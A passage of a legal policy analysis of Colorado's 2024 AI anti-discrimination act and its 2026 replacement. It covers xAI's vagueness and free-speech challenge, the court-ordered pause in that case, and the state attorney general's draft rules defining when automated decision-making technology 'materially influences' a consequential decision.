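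The Ninth Circuit sometimes finds state technology laws too vague. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, decided in 2026, it left in place an injunction against parts of a California child-privacy law because they did not clearly define the prohibited conduct. Those parts restricted the use of children's data and "dark patterns" (interface designs that steer people's choices), and depended largely on whether a practice was "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. Colorado's main definition was less open to a vagueness challenge because a company can look up which hiring practices are unlawful, but not what harms a child's well-being. Colorado is in a different federal circuit, so neither California ruling binds its judges.

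### One official to write and enforce the rules

xAI objects that the attorney general could both write rules under the Act and enforce it, with no one else able to do the latter. It says this let the attorney general "alone" decide what violated the Act, and warns of arbitrary enforcement against political opponents. "Alone" goes too far, because the attorney general would still have had to prove a violation in court. Many American regulators hold both powers. One of them is the Federal Communications Commission, and in *Fox* the Supreme Court objected to its applying a new reading to old broadcasts, not to the combination of powers.

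Under *Hoffman Estates*, later regulations may cure a law's vagueness. Rulemaking also addresses part of the concern in *Grayned* about officials making policy case by case, because Colorado law requires public notice before the attorney general adopts a rule, and the rule then applies to everyone. But rules can cure vagueness only if the attorney general adopts them before enforcement begins. The 2024 Act made rulemaking optional, and the attorney general had adopted no final rules when xAI sued, less than three months before the effective date. The absence of final rules supports xAI's objection more strongly than its point about combined powers does.

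The rulemaking for the 2026 Act suggests that rules can settle doubts but also create new obligations. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for October 26. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the draft rules propose detailed standards for when AI "materially influences" a decision, which would make that term easier to apply. They also extend obligations to "midstream developers", so some companies might learn of their duties from the rules rather than the statute.

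### Whether the stricter speech test applied

The looser test for economic regulation would favor Colorado on most of these points. xAI argues for a stricter test, which requires laws that touch speech to be written with "narrow specificity" so that uncertainty doesn't deter lawful speech. "Diversity", "credible" and "high-level" would all be harder to defend under that test.

Part of xAI's argument depends on model outputs being protected speech. xAI says that Grok's answers communicate ideas as books do and that users have a right to receive them, even if no human wrote them. It cites a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda by mail. xAI also claims protection for its choices in training Grok, comparing those choices to the design of a video game or a social media feed.

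Colorado could have replied that the Act regulated decisions about jobs and loans, regardless of what words the software produced in the process. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being treated as a regulation of speech. A credit score that leads a bank to refuse a loan seems closer to that sign than to a book. The reply is weaker for a general chatbot if the only way to reduce the risk of discrimination in hiring is to change how the chatbot answers everyone.

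The disclosure rules required developers to write and hand over statements, so they raised a speech question even if none of Grok's output counts as speech. A court could have applied the stricter vagueness test to "high-level summaries" and the looser one to "substantial factor".

Much would then have depended on whether the disclosures were commercial speech, which gets less protection. Bernal thought California's disclosures probably were, because they help customers choose between products. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes the judge's finding that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim but had not shown that it was likely to. xAI argues that Colorado's disclosures propose no transaction and so are not commercial. It also argues that compelled statements about a product's risks face the strictest review, citing a 2025 decision by the Colorado federal court where it was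 suing. xAI may have had a better chance on this point in Colorado than in California.

### The Justice Department and the pause

The United States joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI. The Justice Department (2026) alleged only a denial of equal protection, arguing that the Act forced companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

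The Justice Department's silence on vagueness is weak evidence of what its lawyers thought of Count V. The department intervened under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that gives it a right to join equal protection cases, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. In its own complaint, however, the department reads the Act as having a fairly definite meaning. It predicts that deployers would adjust their systems to eliminate demographic disparities, and that doing so would become "the standard for compliance".

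Three days later, at the request of both sides, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused the case without considering the merits. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) suspended all deadlines until the court rules on a preliminary injunction motion that xAI had not yet filed. xAI must file the motion, with an amended complaint if necessary, within 28 days after the state adopts final rules under the 2024 Act or its replacement.

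Until then the attorney general may not open an investigation or bring an enforcement action under either law. The protection covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on the motion, and the wording is not limited to violations by xAI. Because the order also applies to replacement legislation from the 2026 session, it could delay enforcement of the 2026 Act past its January 1, 2027 start date.

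As of November 16, 2026, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists only one event in the case after the May repeal, an attorney's withdrawal in October. It lists no answer from Colorado, amended complaint, injunction motion or dismissal. Federal courts generally treat a challenge to a repealed law as moot, so xAI would have to challenge the 2026 Act in any new motion, and a ruling on the 2024 definitions is now unlikely.

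## How Colorado's officials responded, from the signing statement to the repeal

Colorado's officials took a third position, that the state should keep the law's aim but fix its terms. When Governor Polis signed the Act in 2024, he issued a statement asking legislators to change it before it took effect. According to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024), his main objection was that anti-discrimination laws usually prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He also questioned having a separate anti-discrimination framework for AI, and preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state ones. Pluribus News quotes him calling the Act "a complex compliance regime".

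Polis does not call any term unclear in the passages that reporters quoted. He read "algorithmic discrimination" as covering unintended effects and thought that was bad policy. He was only partly right about the usual approach to discrimination law, since federal employment law already prohibits some unintended disparate impacts. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips reports that he also encouraged legislators to refine definitions, including those of "algorithmic discrimination" and "consequential decisions". He may have wanted the definitions to be clearer, or he may have wanted them to be narrower.

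The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few guardrails, according to the Colorado news site The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Polis's administration had wanted Senator Rodriguez to create a task force instead of regulating. Rodriguez went ahead with the bill despite this, and even though Connecticut's governor had left Colorado to act alone by threatening to veto a matching bill there.

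About 200 business leaders then wrote to Polis about the law, Colorado Politics (2024) reported. In an open letter dated June 13, 2024, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) promised to revise the law, writing that local businesses feared the cost of "an overly broad definition of AI" combined with advance disclosures. They planned to limit the law to the most high-risk systems and to regulate developers rather than small companies that use other firms' software. They also wanted the attorney general to investigate after the fact instead of requiring disclosures beforehand, and were open to delaying the law. The complaints concerned breadth and cost, and none of the four contested terms appears in the letter.

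### The task force

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024) had meanwhile created an Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force. Rodriguez chaired the 26-member group, which included Matt Scherer of CDT, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, Ruthie Barko of the trade group TechNet and Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the task force heard from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, from civil liberties groups and from state agencies.

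The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorts the proposed changes into four categories by how close the two sides were to agreement. The category with apparent consensus contains only "a handful of relatively minor" changes, and the report names none of them.

Both sides agreed that the definition of "consequential decision" needed revision but disagreed about the details. The task force suggested defining the covered decisions more specifically, to give companies "greater clarity", without leaving out uses of AI that significantly affect consumers and workers.

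The definition of "algorithmic discrimination" was harder to agree on because industry and public interest groups disagreed strongly about what companies should have to do to prevent discrimination and how the state should enforce those requirements. Neither side had much reason to settle the definition before it knew what duties would follow.

"Substantial factor" and the duty of care fell in the last category, "firm disagreement", for which the task force made no substantive recommendations. Members could not agree whether the law should have a duty of care at all. They also could not agree on the small business exemption, the scope of the attorney general's rulemaking or whether companies should get a chance to fix violations before enforcement.

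The task force discussed only one of the four terms as a problem of clarity, and that term was the closest to a solution. "Substantial factor" determined how many systems the law covered, and better drafting could not settle a disagreement over how many it should cover. Byte Back reported after the final hearing that the members had formed two coalitions, public interest and industry, and that the division between them "still runs deep".

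### The delay

In the spring of 2025, a bill to amend the Act and a late attempt to postpone it by amendment both failed. On May 5, Polis, Weiser and other officials publicly asked for a delay until January 2027. In a special session in August, legislators moved the Act's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, a change that DLA Piper's *Colorado* dates to August 28. They did not change the definitions, so companies that had been unable to interpret "substantial factor" in 2024 had five more months to comply with the same wording.

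### The 2026 Act, term by term

Colorado replaced the act the following spring, after a work group issued a proposal in March. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the changes to a bipartisan legislative committee's report. Rodriguez sponsored both the old bill and the new one, which had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

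The 2026 Act drops the label "high-risk" and applies to "covered" automated decision-making technology, or ADMT. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a recommendation, that someone uses "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. ADMT is covered if someone uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The 2024 Act applied only to systems that infer how to generate their outputs. The new definition has no such condition, so the 2026 Act, though lighter, can also cover a simple scoring formula.

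The list of everyday technologies was redundant in the 2024 Act, but in the new Act it excludes calculators, databases and firewalls from the definition however people use them. The new Act also excludes a tool that a person uses solely to summarize, organize or translate information "for human review of administrative processing". The "of" looks like a mistake for "or", and the phrase, read literally, may not cover a hiring decision. A separate exclusion covers summaries that contain no score, ranking or inference that materially influences the decision. The new law therefore probably does not cover a recruiter who reads a chatbot's plain summaries of cover letters.

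General chatbots that talk to consumers are also excluded if nobody markets, configures or intends them for use in consequential decisions and their use policies prohibit that use. xAI's terms for Grok already contain something close to this prohibition.

A "consequential decision" is now a decision about someone's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for something in one of seven areas. The definition no longer depends on a "material legal or similarly significant effect", and it drops legal services, the eighth area in the 2024 Act. A difference in price or terms counts only if it is reasonably likely to materially limit, delay, effectively deny or fundamentally alter access.

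This gives industry much of the narrower scope that BSA wanted. The definition probably doesn't cover a lender whose software charges one ethnic group slightly more, but it does if the markup is large enough to drive borrowers away. Companies still have to judge when a markup reaches that point. The Act explicitly excludes advertising, which settles Dean Ball's question about job advertisements on social media.

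"Materially influence" replaced "substantial factor". To meet the new standard, a system's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning one large enough to matter. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or by otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

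The 2024 Act required only that an output be capable of altering the outcome, while the new test requires that it actually affect the outcome. This standard is close to what BSA had proposed and just as hard to apply in advance. The examples help because they treat scoring and ranking as ways of affecting an outcome, but they don't make clear whether the test is met when a recruiter has a score on screen and ignores it.

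The new act probably covers software that automatically rejects incomplete job applications, which the 2024 Act probably did not. The exclusion for "narrow procedural tasks" now appears to apply only when the task does not materially influence a consequential decision, and automatically rejecting an application does. The employer would have to give applicants notice, an explanation and possibly a human review, but would not have to assess the software for discrimination.

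The repeal removed the duty of reasonable care, along with the impact assessments and risk management programs, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes. Deployers must instead tell people beforehand that they use covered ADMT. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the technology's role. That person can also ask how to correct wrong data and request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Except for the "commercially reasonable" standard, most of these duties are specific enough for a company to check with a calendar and a template, unlike the duty of reasonable care.

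The 2026 Act does not replace "algorithmic discrimination" with another term. It leaves discrimination to existing state law, chiefly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, under which courts may hold developers and deployers liable for decisions that covered automated decision-making technology materially influenced. Courts must apportion fault between the developer and the deployer. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. The 2026 Act voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, and complying with the Act is not a defense to a discrimination claim.

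The new law has no list of protected grounds, which ends the argument over whether the state had created a new disparate-impact rule for grounds such as limited English proficiency. It raises a smaller question about developers' liability. The Act says developers "may be held liable" under anti-discrimination law, but also that it creates no new private right to sue. A rejected applicant who sues the maker of the hiring software may therefore have to persuade a court that existing law already covered a company that was never going to employ them.

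The new law addresses the concerns in Polis's signing statement better than it fulfills the promises of June 2024. It removes Colorado's separate anti-discrimination rule for AI, but it relies on disclosure, which the three officials had wanted to move away from, and puts most of the duties on deployers rather than developers. Polis called the new Act "a model for the rest of the country", according to AM 1460 The Answer's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026).

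The Act also reduces a company's legal risk if it misreads a term. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company notice and 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if the violation can be fixed and is neither knowing nor repeated.

### The dispute moves to "materially influence"

The Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on the explanations and on consumers' rights by January 1, 2027. Rules on "materially influence" are optional, though the Act expressly allows them to include presumptions, examples and "objective indicators". Many commenters asked for such rules over the summer. The trade group CCIA (2026) complained that "non-de minimis" was a far lower threshold than California's, which requires the technology to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. It asked for rules to tighten Colorado's threshold.

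On August 11 the Colorado Department of Law offered two alternative definitions of a de minimis factor. Under Standard 1, a de minimis factor has "only a trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome, and an output can exceed that even if other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a de minimis factor is "not a substantial factor", and an output may qualify as de minimis if independent factors played "a significantly larger role". Standard 2 brings back the phrase "substantial factor", which legislators had just removed, without its 2024 definition.

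Both standards presume material influence when a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output is about the person concerned and consistent with the result, and either the decision-maker reviewed it or someone used it to screen what the decision-maker saw. Fisher Phillips thinks this describes most software for screening applicants and ranking résumés.

The standards differ mainly in how a company can rebut the presumption. Suppose a recruiter sees that software has scored an applicant 41 out of 100, reads the application, agrees that the applicant has too little experience and rejects it. Under Standard 1, the employer would have trouble showing that the Act doesn't apply, because the recruiter saw the score first, followed it and recorded no earlier judgment. Under Standard 2, the employer could probably rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed the application,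 found support there for the rejection, and had the knowledge and authority to decide otherwise. Byte Back also concludes that companies would find it easier to stay outside the law under Standard 2.

Standard 1 fits the statute better. "De minimis" ordinarily means trivial, and the Act excludes "trivial" uses. A score that mattered somewhat, but less than the interview, is not trivial, yet Standard 2 could exempt it. The attorney general has power to clarify the term, but Standard 2 comes close to changing it. Standard 2 also revives CDT's worry about rubber-stamping. An employer would need evidence of real independent review, but the employer would first decide for itself whether it qualified for the exemption, and an applicant who receives no notice has little reason to ask for that evidence.

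The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of October 6, according to comments from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber welcomed the choice but objected to the presumption, arguing that its "consistent with the outcome" condition "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the software, although the Act requires an output to affect the outcome.

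The Chamber is right that agreement does not prove influence. But the presumption is rebuttable, and under the interim draft, independent review of substantial information counts as a rebuttal. The condition is also easy to apply, since a company can compare the score with the decision. The Chamber's preferred test is whether other information played a "significantly larger role", which requires someone to judge how much each piece of information influenced a recruiter.

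The Chamber also asked the department to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as "if-then" cutoffs, which might again exclude the filter for incomplete applications from the law. The Act's definition of ADMT gives little support for such an exemption, because it depends only on whether technology computes an output from personal data. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft, gives an example very close to the filter, in which an employer that removes someone from the applicant pool over incomplete information must say so and list what was missing, such as five years of employment history.

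The interim draft lets a company rebut the presumption by pointing to a consistently applied cutoff, but the Chamber complains that some of the draft's examples conflict with this provision. An employer that always rejects incomplete applications could reasonably be unsure whether to follow the provision or the examples.

Other provisions of the August draft are more exact. A company could not explain a rejection by citing its "internal standards or policies", and would have to disclose any score that was a principal reason for it. A company unable to explain how the software influenced the decision would be in violation. The department was less sure who counts as a deployer, and asked for comments on which company should send the explanations when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the result.

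Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups asked for changes and more time at the public hearing on October 26. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed comments the same day urging stronger rules. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and required compliance. The department had said only that the attorney general would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations." The Chamber pointed out that this statement was not binding and that the department had not defined the phrase. The statement is a weak answer to the vagueness objection because the attorney general would still choose whom to pursue.

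The attorney general does not appear to have adopted final rules as of early December 2026. On November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the compliance date. Davis Polk says the Act takes effect then only if the attorney general finishes the rules, but the statute contains no such condition. The attorney general could also meet the rulemaking deadline without defining "materially influence", since the Act requires rules only on the other subjects. Companies would then owe duties from January 1 under a threshold that no rule had explained, although the pause in xAI's lawsuit would temporarily keep the attorney general from enforcing them.
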